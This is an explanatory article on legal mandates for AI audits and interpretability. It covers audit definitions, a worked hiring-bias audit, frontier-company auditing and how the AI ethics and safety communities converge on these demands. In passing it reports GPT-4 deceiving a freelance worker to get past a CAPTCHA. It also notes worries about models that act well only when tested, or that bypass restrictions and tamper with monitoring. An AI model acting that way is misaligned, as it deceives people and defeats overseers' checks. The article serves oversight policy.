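# Mandatory audits and interpretability requirements for AI: the shared policy demand of the ethics and safety communities

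## What are AI audits and interpretable AI systems?

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against a stated standard. An interpretable AI system is one that people can understand well enough to explain how it arrives at its outputs. Two groups that often disagree, the AI ethics and AI safety communities, want the law to require both. The ethics community concentrates on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, and the safety community on severe harms that more capable systems could cause. Legislatures have begun to write outside audits into law, but there is still no agreed test for whether an advanced model meets an interpretability requirement.

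An employer might buy software that scores job applications and ranks the applicants. The software may rank women lower for reasons unrelated to the job, and a rejected applicant may never learn why. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, recounts a 2018 case in which Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against female applicants.

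A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, raises other worries. It can write software and, when connected to the right tools, open files, run programs and send messages. A criminal might use it to prepare a cyberattack. It might also delete data or bypass a security restriction while carrying out a task that its user thought harmless. It is harder to examine than the hiring tool, which makes one kind of decision thousands of times, because nobody can list in advance everything that users will ask it to do.

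### Why a trained network is hard to read

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, so an inspector can find, for example, the line of code that rejects applicants without a driving licence. A neural network, the technology in most current AI, has no such line. It consists of layers of simple units, or "neurons". Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and a constant, applies a fixed function to the total, and passes the output to the next layer. Large language models add further operations, but they are still long chains of arithmetic.

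A training program sets the network's weights, so nobody chooses them by hand. It feeds the network examples, measures its errors and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce them. The resulting behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, which anyone with the file can read, but no labels explain what each number does. Individual neurons are also hard to interpret. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that training pushes a network to represent more features than it has neurons, so one neuron helps encode several unrelated concepts.

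People call such a system a black box, a term that *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a guide to data analysis, applies both to models too complicated for a human to understand and to models that their owners keep secret. A hiring tool might be a simple formula that the vendor refuses to disclose. Anyone can download an open-weight model and see all its numbers, but still not understand how it works. The difference matters for law because a statute can order a vendor to open its files to an inspector, but it can't make billions of weights intelligible if nobody knows how to read them.

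### Audits and other kinds of check

Bogen (2025) observed in *Assessing AI* that people often use auditing, evaluation, red-teaming and assurance interchangeably, which leads them to expect different things from the same exercise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its terms more clearly, with the companies that train the most capable models in mind. An evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation running it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit can draw on both, and adds a qualified examiner, a systematic procedure and a claim or standard to judge against.

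Counting how often the hiring tool shortlists men and women is therefore an evaluation. The count becomes evidence in an audit when an examiner confirms that the data are genuine, checks whether the gap between men and women exceeds what a rule allows, and reports a conclusion. Testing whether the general-purpose model can break into a practice network is also an evaluation. An auditor would also ask whether the company ran that test on the version it released, and whether the company then followed its own safety policy. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) also emphasises the standard, describing an audit as comparing a product's real behaviour with clearly stated expectations.

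An audit can cover more than the finished product. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should examine the whole development process, partly because an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that tests of the final model alone would miss.

Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke harmful outputs or find weaknesses. Bogen separates two purposes that call for different testers. Discovering unforeseen harms requires a broad group that is free to explore, while testing a particular safeguard requires specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. A company's statement that it "red-teamed" a model means little unless the reader knows which purpose it had.

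Certification is a formal statement that a system or organisation has met a standard, usually based on an audit. Certifying AI is difficult because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse or go back for review when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. It is also unclear what a certificate could guarantee. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) listed certifying the settings in which a system will work well among the problems that still needed technical research.

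An incident investigation tries to identify the causes of something that has already gone wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, has analysed crashes of self-driving cars. Its findings can help auditors decide what to look for in later audits.

### Who does the checking

Internal assessors work for the company whose system they examine. They usually have the best access and can get problems fixed quickly, but the public rarely sees their results, and managers with a product to launch can overrule them. Contracted assessors come from outside the company and work for a fee. Independent assessors have no obligations to the company. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, was an independent assessor when it analysed a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. It found that the tool more often wrongly flagged Black defendants than white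 defendants as likely to reoffend.

A third-party audit is a check of an AI system or its developer, against a stated standard, by a body independent of both the developer and its customers. Researchers disagree about whether a consultant paid by the developer can count as a third-party auditor. *Who Audits the Auditors?* classes audits by contractors as second-party and reserves "third-party" for audits by people with no contractual tie to the company. Raji and colleagues follow an older convention from other industries, in which a second-party audit is done by a business partner, such as a customer checking a supplier, and a third-party auditor may be hired specifically for the job. Their example is Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook hired to assess the human-rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. They add that the work of the journalists and academics who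 exposed many of the best-known failures does not conventionally count as auditing.

This dispute has practical consequences. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, marketed a study of its product as a third-party audit. The company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors, and many members of the research community where the study appeared objected in an open letter. HireVue, a competitor, hired an auditing firm and then put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results. Both companies had let outsiders in, so the labels are less useful here than Bogen's questions about whether the company controls which systems the assessor sees, what the assessor may ask, and what the assessor may publish.

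The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are notoriously difficult to build.

### Four meanings of interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. Lawmakers who demand it could mean at least four things.

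A rejected applicant wants a decision explanation, an account of why the tool produced this particular result. Software can generate one afterwards by changing one item on the application at a time and checking the effect on the score. If removing a two-year gap in employment raises the score more than any other change, the software gives the gap as the reason. This method requires no knowledge of the network's internals, but it produces a separate, simpler account that may not match the real calculation. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, such after-the-fact explanations suit compliance work, where the main concern is whether a human observer finds them satisfying, but safety needs something more demanding.

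An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation, so it needs no separate explanation that might not match. Suppose the hiring tool gave three points for a required licence, one for each year of relevant experience up to five, and two for passing a work test, and shortlisted everyone with seven or more. An applicant with the licence, two years' experience and no test pass would score five and could see what was missing. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that designers should build such models for important decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A readable model can still be unfair, but its unfairness is easier to find. Rudin's examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, and her remedy does not extend to general-purpose models, because a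 model simple enough to read cannot do tasks such as writing working software on request.

Some researchers study large networks through mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and activity. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name, and circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a step of the computation. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with explaining a single output. A mechanistic explanation uses the weights, constants and activity of the network's layers (the W, b and h of the formula above) and aims to account for how the whole model works. Researchers can test such explanations. If they believe that a certain circuit makes a model refuse dangerous requests, they can disable it and see whether the refusals stop. Techniques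 that depend on one network design may not work on another. Most techniques also need direct access to weights and activity, as Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, so an outsider who can only send a model questions cannot use them.

The fourth meaning is the ability to read a model's written reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reviewers can read this text without special tools, and it can reveal capabilities and risks that the final answer does not show. But the text is itself an output of the network, and a sensible-looking argument does not prove that the network's calculation followed it. Legislators also did not have such transcripts in mind. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that European data-protection and AI rules largely concern systems and decisions. The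 paper expects compliance for a model that acts in many steps to depend more on reconstructing the inputs, the tools the model used, the approvals people gave and the outcomes.

Audits and interpretability can each exist without the other. ProPublica found its disparity by comparing scores with what defendants later did, and did not need to see the formula. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that behavioural tests alone cannot give a full understanding of a model, though it accepts that methods simpler than mechanistic analysis are sometimes enough. Audits can also use interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues cite a safety audit of Claude in which Anthropic, the model's developer, analysed its internal activity.

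### What a legal mandate has to settle

A law that requires audits or interpretability has five parts: who is covered, what they must do, who checks that they do it, what gets reported, and what happens if they fail. Raji and colleagues identified similar design features by comparing audit schemes in fields such as finance, healthcare and environmental protection.

For the hiring tool, people already disagree about whether the duty should fall on the employer, the vendor or both. For general-purpose models, drafters need a threshold to decide which ones to cover. Brundage and colleagues would cover systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, while US state laws base the threshold on the computation used in training.

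An audit requirement can be too narrow to protect anyone. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised its product as "100% accurate across all demographic groups", citing a civil-liberties group's test method. But the main legal complaint against the company was about how it had obtained its pictures of people's faces, not about accuracy. This problem is harder to avoid with an interpretability requirement, because the drafter must first decide which of the four meanings of interpretability to use.

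Audit provisions have to specify who selects and pays the assessor and what the assessor may see. Every scheme that Raji and colleagues surveyed gives auditors some way to get confidential information, which outside examiners of AI have struggled to obtain. Reporting rules determine who sees which findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest full reports for company boards and, in some cases, regulators, with redacted versions for everyone else. The final element is a set of consequences, such as an order to fix the fault, a fine or a ban on using the system, without which a company can ignore the findings.

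### The two communities

The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates who work mainly on present harms, including discrimination, surveillance and decisions that people cannot contest. They trace many of these harms to the institutions that build and use AI, and to past inequalities reflected in the data, so their remedies include public participation and regulation as well as better engineering.

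The AI safety community consists of researchers and advocates who work mainly on severe harms from more capable AI, such as catastrophic misuse and loss of human control. Much of their work is technical and involves making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, and inspecting models' internals. The scope of the field is disputed, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that limiting it to future catastrophes would sideline research on present harms and the experts who do it.

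AI ethics and safety researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. They left out preprints, where much safety research first appears, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, included preprints. They collected 3,555 papers and used a language model to score how far each of the 3,536 with full text available engaged with the other field. Based on those scores, 95.4% were classed as disengaged. Even so, their comparison of research topics found that both fields are concerned with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

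## Why do AI ethics and AI safety advocates both ask for these rules?

Ethics and safety researchers rarely write papers together, but Arnold and Toner (2024) argued in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that the two communities want enough of the same laws to lobby together. Arnold and Toner, both at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the quarrel between the communities was helping the technology industry. Many ethics advocates dismissed fears of human extinction as hype, or as a trick to draw attention away from damage that products were already doing, while many safety advocates treated that damage as trivial beside the disasters they feared. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, most of which made no progress, and opponents of regulation were playing down both present harms and future catastrophes.

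Arnold and Toner proposed policies that each side could support for its own reasons: more money and technical staff for regulators, research into better ways of measuring AI systems, third-party audits, a public system for recording AI incidents, compulsory disclosure by developers of high-stakes systems, and clear rules on who is liable when AI causes damage.

Auditing is on the list because better tests help little if companies can choose which ones to run. Developers carried out nearly all the detailed risk assessments themselves, and without standard measures a marketing team could pick a few flattering results. Arnold and Toner wanted outside auditors to assess both the products and how companies manage risk, as already happens in accounting and aviation. They suggested that the US government require third-party certification for at least some of the AI systems it buys, which would give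 auditors paying customers. They also proposed a government-backed supervisor for the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies.

Their list contains no interpretability requirement. The disclosure they had in mind would cover training data, internal test results and risk-management practices, but a company could disclose all of this and still be unable to explain why its model gave a particular answer. Most of the documents setting out the two communities' demands also lack this requirement.

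### What each side has asked for

Ethics researchers were asking for compulsory audits before ChatGPT made AI a mainstream political subject. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, published in 2022, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people and 189 organisations that audit AI or do closely related work. They collected 152 anonymous survey responses from this group and interviewed ten industry leaders. The first of their six recommendations was to require the owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards. The other five were that companies tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them, that they disclose the key findings of audits, that auditors consider real-world harm, that they involve the people a system is most likely to hurt, and that auditors themselves be evaluated. Many of those consulted would gain work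 from an audit mandate, so the survey is better evidence of what practitioners want than of opinion across the ethics community.

The best-known demand from the safety side is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. During the pause, companies and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The letter also asked developers to work with governments on "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem". It mentioned interpretability once, in a list of qualities that researchers should try to improve, and did not ask for a law requiring it.

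Three weeks later the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) put mandatory third-party auditing first among seven recommendations. The rule would apply to models that were general-purpose, that took large amounts of computing power to train, or that developers intended for settings where they could affect people's rights or wellbeing. An accredited auditor would have to certify such a model before anyone deployed it, and the developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the risks and disclose those that remained. The institute's examples included credit-scoring software that discriminates against ethnic groups and models that could help people make weapons. The safety organisation's proposal was therefore broad enough to cover the biased hiring tool. None of the seven recommendations would require interpretability.

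The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected to being associated with the letter and accused the institute of ignoring harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but mainly wanted regulation that enforces transparency. Companies would have to disclose their training data and model architectures (the design of the network, such as how its layers connect) and be accountable for what their products generate. The statement does not call for audits or interpretable models.

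That spring, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked specialists to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, and AGI labs are companies that aim to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied, 25 of them from the labs. Ninety-eight per cent of respondents agreed that labs should have third parties audit their models. On a scale from −2 to 2 ("strongly agree"), model audits averaged 1.8 and third-party audits of a lab's governance averaged 1.3, perhaps because fewer respondents had heard of governance audits.

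The 98% figure is weak evidence of support for a law. Respondents were rating what labs should do, and someone could agree that a lab should hire an auditor while opposing a legal duty to do so. Support was noticeably weaker when a statement involved the government, and notifying a state body before deploying a powerful model averaged only 0.9. Agreement was also high throughout the survey, averaging 85% across all 50 statements. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, and that more detailed proposals would have divided respondents more.

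The ethics side's demand had become more specific by November 2023, when the UK government held its AI Safety Summit. Twelve organisations and individuals who attended, including the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), signed CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). The communique called for laws requiring independent testing at every stage of development and deployment, with legal liability, redress for people harmed and new powers for regulators to impose sanctions. It also said that regulators and researchers should set the terms of assessors' access. Most signatories, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, work mainly on present harms, but the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that studies extreme risks, also signed.

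### Why each side wants outside checks

Ethics advocates start with failures that have already happened. CDT and its co-signatories pointed to a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy lapses and other harms, when software was already influencing workers' pay and access to social benefits. The people affected can seldom prove what went wrong. A rejected job applicant sees only their own result, and discovering that a hiring tool ranks women lower requires access to thousands of decisions. An audit can supply that evidence and help establish who is responsible. Gebru and colleagues objected to talk of "powerful digital minds" partly because it shifts responsibility from companies to machines.

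Safety advocates want auditors to find problems before they hurt anyone. The Future of Life Institute noted in its policy paper that a general-purpose model can have abilities its developer did not plan and does not know about. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test it for abilities such as persuasion and long-term planning. OpenAI's report described how GPT-4 deceived a freelance worker into helping it past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Safety researchers also worry about a model that behaves well when it detects a test and pursues another aim when it doesn't. Such a model could pass every behavioural test, which is one reason these researchers want to inspect the network itself.

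Each side also has its own reason for wanting these rules to be law. CDT and its co-signatories said experience had shown that enforceable rules work better than voluntary measures. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a forum post from the safety side, argues that a company that delays a release to fix a fault can lose customers to a rival that releases anyway, so standards that companies set for themselves tend to weaken. If every company needs an independent audit finding before release, none of them gains by skipping the audit.

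Both cases involve a conflict of interest. A developer loses money if it reports that its own system is unfit to sell, whether the fault is a bias against women or an ability to break into computer networks. The two sides even use the same metaphor. The signatories at the UK summit said companies must not be allowed to "mark their own homework", and Arnold and Toner said they shouldn't be "grading" it.

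At least one leading developer, Anthropic, has accepted the need for outside evaluation. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that promotes outside verification, reported in 2026 that Anthropic had published a policy framework stating that "self-assessment is not enough". Anthropic called for qualified independent evaluators and for safeguards to stop developers shopping around for lenient ones. By contrast, Raji and colleagues quote Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor, as saying that internal audits might be "better than regulations".

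The conflict-of-interest argument only works if the outside auditor is independent in practice. Raji and colleagues warn that audits of companies' social and environmental conduct have often lacked this independence, because the company chose or paid the auditor, or kept the findings behind a non-disclosure agreement. An audit law that allowed the same arrangements would leave the original conflict of interest largely in place.

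Legal scholars call this kind of accord an incompletely theorized agreement. The parties agree on a practical measure without settling the principles that would justify it, usually because the problem is urgent and the argument over principles seems unlikely to end soon. For example, countries with very different ideas about where rights come from endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Similarly, ethics advocates who regard extinction scenarios as fantasy can support the same audit law as safety advocates who consider biased hiring software a minor problem.

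An agreement like this between ethics and safety advocates can break down when circumstances change and they find that they expected different things from it. It can also keep them from having an argument that might have led to a better policy. With audits, the more likely problem is that they have agreed on little more than the word "audit". A rule that hiring software must pass three named tests before sale is specific enough to support or oppose, but a promise of "responsible auditing" leaves most of the disagreement to be settled later.

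### Do the two fields mean the same thing?

Researchers who seldom work together have few chances to notice that they use a word differently. Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the ethics and safety fields are. They filtered 102,329 conference papers, first with lists of ethics and safety keywords and then with a language model. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of the remaining papers, linking people who had written together. Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected by five links or fewer. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the share rose to 21.5%, which suggests that the distance between the fields does not simply come from the shape of the network.

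They also stress that few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. This is less striking because the figure was still 53% with the labels shuffled, so most of that concentration would exist in this network even without a divide. About half of the authors in the network had also used keywords from both fields, so the finding that 83% of collaborations stay within one field does not mean that most authors ignore the other field's subjects.

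In one version of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study of ethics and safety papers, a single author read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned it up to three categories of risk or remedy. The lack of interpretability was a prominent concern in both fields. Ethics papers dealt with automated decisions that came with no explanation, or with one the affected person could not use, while safety papers concentrated on mechanistic interpretability as a way to understand, monitor and control models.

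The two fields also want explanations for different purposes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers mostly want them so that people can hold someone accountable after a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Both fields use after-the-fact explanations, and some ethics researchers have borrowed tools from mechanistic interpretability to look for bias inside models. But it is still mostly safety researchers who study circuits in detail, and they almost never involve affected people directly in their research.

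One person's reading of abstracts can miss a lot, and the ethics papers came from only two conferences, which leaves out much work in law and philosophy. The broad contrast is still plausible because it matches each community's stated fears. There are also signs that the fields are moving closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the language of the two fields' abstracts had grown more similar over the years, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers, though they caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform.

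The two communities need different kinds of explanation, which is a serious problem for an interpretability law. A list of the factors that counted against a job applicant would not help an engineer who suspects that a model has hidden aims, and a diagram of the model's circuits would be useless to the applicant. Both communities could campaign for a bill that required "interpretable AI" and then disagree once a regulator had to define the term. Some safety advocates might prefer a definition that no current model could meet, because it would slow development.

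### Does the agreement survive the choice of what to audit for?

Audits are an easier demand to share, because an auditor can check for several things and one law can set different tests for different systems. But somebody has to decide which systems and harms the law covers. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 proposal covered both communities' concerns. Brundage and colleagues propose narrower audits of safety and security practices. A law with that scope could do a great deal about cyberattacks without addressing a small vendor's biased hiring software.

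The communities also differ over when and where an audit should take place. Safety advocates need many checks done before release, because a dangerous ability may cause harm soon afterwards. The signatories at the UK summit wanted assessors to examine systems in the settings where people use them, and to ask whether AI was suitable for the task at all. Tests in a developer's laboratory can show whether a model will help write malicious code, but not whether a welfare office should let it decide who receives benefits, because that depends on the office's staff, its appeals process and the people who apply.

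*Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends involving the people most at risk of harm in audits. This is practical when auditors are checking whether a hiring tool treats disabled applicants fairly, but much less so when they are testing whether a model could help someone create a pathogen, because everyone could be at risk and the details of the test may themselves be dangerous to share.

The two kinds of audit are still compatible. The agreement can last if one law covers both, or if each has its own law and both sides support both laws. It becomes harder to maintain when legislators have time for only one bill, or a regulator has money for only one team of specialists. Roytburg and Miller describe the two complaints that would then return. Ethics advocates say that speculative catastrophes take money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that demands for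 "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system. An auditor would have the same problem, because these demands don't state a standard to check against.

The two causes have joined forces in public a few times. In October 2023, Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, and the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, sent congressional leaders a letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. They backed a federal licensing system similar to one that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. The system they backed would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. They rejected what they called the "false choice" between present harms and future threats.

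A much larger coalition issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026)* in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), lists faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations among the declaration's supporters. Signatories include the campaign group PauseAI and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who both warn of catastrophe, alongside the consumer group Public Citizen and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute. They want independent oversight of highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control. They also want chatbots tested before release for effects such as increased suicidal thinking, a present harm.

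The declaration also comes closer to an interpretability requirement than the campaign documents of 2023. It calls for "Failure Transparency", which means that when an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why and who is responsible. An ethics advocate could read this as a right to an explanation, and a safety advocate as a reason to study the network's internals. Because the declaration is not a bill, people could sign it without agreeing on which models to cover, who would audit them or what penalties to impose.

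Some people on the ethics side doubt that the alliance is worth having. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the pause letter promoted a view of AI that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute objected to the licensing schemes that speakers proposed at a 2023 Senate hearing. She told The Verge, in *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise", after which companies would carry on as before without facing real liability. The same could happen with audits, which might then make harmful systems look acceptable.

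Safety advocates who think nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system may regard any audit certificate as false reassurance, and many of them want a prohibition instead. The declaration's supporters called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Someone with this view can still favour audits of today's models, but would not accept a clean audit as permission to build their successors.

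*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits (2024)*, a critique from within the fairness field, warns that traditional audit firms, standards bodies and venture capital are already shaping the audit market and may turn legal duties into services that suit their own businesses. It urges researchers to consider "whose vision of 'auditing'" they have in mind when they use the term. If campaigners from either camp win an audit law but leave the standards to the firms that sell audits, those firms could decide what counts as harm.

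## What does an AI audit check, and against what standard?

Audit firms can decide what counts as harm only if nobody else has settled what an auditor must look for. The steps of an audit are less disputed, because AI auditors can borrow them from older kinds of audit. The auditor and the client, or a law, first set the scope (which system, which risks and what period) and then the standard to judge against. The auditor gathers evidence, runs tests, writes up the findings and gives an opinion, which is an overall conclusion with some indication of how firmly the auditor holds it. The company corrects the faults, and the auditor returns later because the system will have changed.

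An auditor who chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can choose one that the client meets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors record their questions, measurements and criteria in advance, as many scientists do before an experiment.

### A bias audit of a hiring tool

Suppose an auditor examines whether software that shortlists job applicants selects women much less often than men. The audit covers one employer's use of the tool for one kind of job over six months. The evidence is a record of every application, with the applicant's sex and the tool's decision. The auditor has to check that the record is complete, since a vendor might leave out vacancies with bad results, and that the decisions came from the version now in use.

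The usual test is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Say the tool shortlisted 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women:

- Men's selection rate: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40
- Women's selection rate: 24 ÷ 80 = 0.30
- Women's impact ratio: 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US laws against job discrimination, has traditionally treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The auditor's finding is a ratio of 0.75. If the audit uses 0.80 as its standard, the auditor's opinion is that the tool did not meet the standard over these six months. The vendor then looks for the cause. If the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and a larger share of the women than of the men have such gaps, the vendor can remove that item and the auditor can repeat the count.

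With only 180 applicants, chance has a large effect on the result. Two more women on the shortlist would have raised the ratio to 0.81, and the tool would have passed. Even if the tool treated men and women identically, a gap at least this wide would appear in about one sample in six.

The ratio also doesn't account for who was qualified. If exactly 40 of the men and 24 of the women were qualified, and the tool chose those 64 people, it made no mistakes and still scored 0.75. If 40 of the women were qualified, it rejected at least 16 of them and got the same score. An employer could also raise the ratio to 1.00 by shortlisting 30 men instead of 40, without shortlisting any more women.

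Averages can also hide disparities that affect smaller groups. A tool that shortlists 40 of 100 men and 32 of 80 women selects both at the same 40% rate, a ratio of 1, but those 32 women might include 30 of 60 white women and only 2 of 20 Black women. New York City's hiring law requires ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that a law requiring one fairness measure may do nothing about other kinds of bias. It could even widen disparities, because some measures are statistically incompatible. For example, if men and women in an applicant pool are qualified at different rates, no tool can both select the two groups at the same rate and choose exactly the qualified people. They also point out that an impact ratio doesn't show whether the employer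 needs the practice or whether a less discriminatory one would serve the same purpose, both of which matter in a discrimination case.

The ratio is still worth calculating because it takes little work, anyone with the same records can check it, and a low figure gives an investigator a reason to look at who was rejected and why.

### Auditing a whole company

A general-purpose model doesn't produce a shortlist that an auditor could count. The most detailed plan for auditing the companies that build such models is *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has a stake in the idea because he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026 to press for outside audits (Fortune, 2026).

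The plan covers four kinds of risk. Criminals or governments may misuse a model, for instance in a cyberattack. A model may do something nobody intended, such as permanently deleting important files. Thieves may steal a model or its users' data. Finally, using a chatbot may harm people, by making them dependent on it or encouraging them to hurt themselves. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a record of AI failures, and found that it covered every case that involved both a frontier system and very significant harm.

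The ethics community would notice that the list leaves out wider economic disruption and the gradual loss of human skills, and that the plan does not cover companies that only use someone else's model. Brundage and colleagues expect other assessments to cover those companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

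For the risks it covers, the plan would have auditors examine the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one model can still misjudge the danger. The public chatbot may be well controlled while staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The same model can quickly become riskier if an engineer connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still contribute to harm when other software lets it chain many actions together. And a thief who copies the weights from a poorly guarded server can run the model without the public product's filters.

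Auditors would look at the company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. A large block of unexplained computing time might be a training run that the company never mentioned. Interviews may show that managers routinely waive a rule that looks strict on paper.

Suppose a developer claims that it tested its newest model for the ability to break into computer networks, that the model scored below the limit in the company's safety policy, and that managers followed the policy when they approved the release. The audit might go as follows:

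1. **Scope.** The auditor includes the released model, any stronger internal versions, the security of the weights and the decision to release.
2. **Standard.** The auditor uses the company's policy, the applicable law and good practice in the industry.
3. **Evidence.** The company supplies test logs, records of the release decision and interviews with staff, and the depth of this access limits what the auditor can conclude.
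4. **Tests.** The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, adds others of its own, tries the model with its safeguards switched off, and confirms that customers receive the model that was tested.
5. **Findings.** The company sees a draft and can correct factual errors. The auditor keeps a record of its objections.
6. **Opinion.** The report sets out the conclusions, the reasoning, the level of confidence and anything the auditor could not examine.
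7. **Correction.** The auditor recommends repairs, and the company can make them before the results come out.
8. **Repetition.** Auditors review slow-moving matters such as management once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident prompts an extra review, and monitoring software watches the settings that change daily.

It is hard to decide when an audit should be repeated. Guha and colleagues caution that requiring an audit after every update could discourage companies from fixing faults quickly. Brundage and colleagues would limit new reviews to significant changes, but they concede that there is no agreement on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger one.

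### Four levels of assurance

An auditor might report "no evidence of dangerous capabilities" after three weeks of work or after three years, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence each audit supports. The levels do not rate the company's safety. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

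| Level | Typical work | What a favourable report lets a reader conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, mainly by querying it, with some internal documents | Standard tests and a review of documents turned up no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take skill to draw out, practices that differ from the documents, anything the company hid |
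| AAL-2, moderate | Several months with internal records, staff interviews and repeats of some company tests | The company did what it said in the areas the auditor sampled | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years with full access to models and records, and constant monitoring | The main safety claims hold, and the company has no undisclosed major training run | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring, or compromised hardware |
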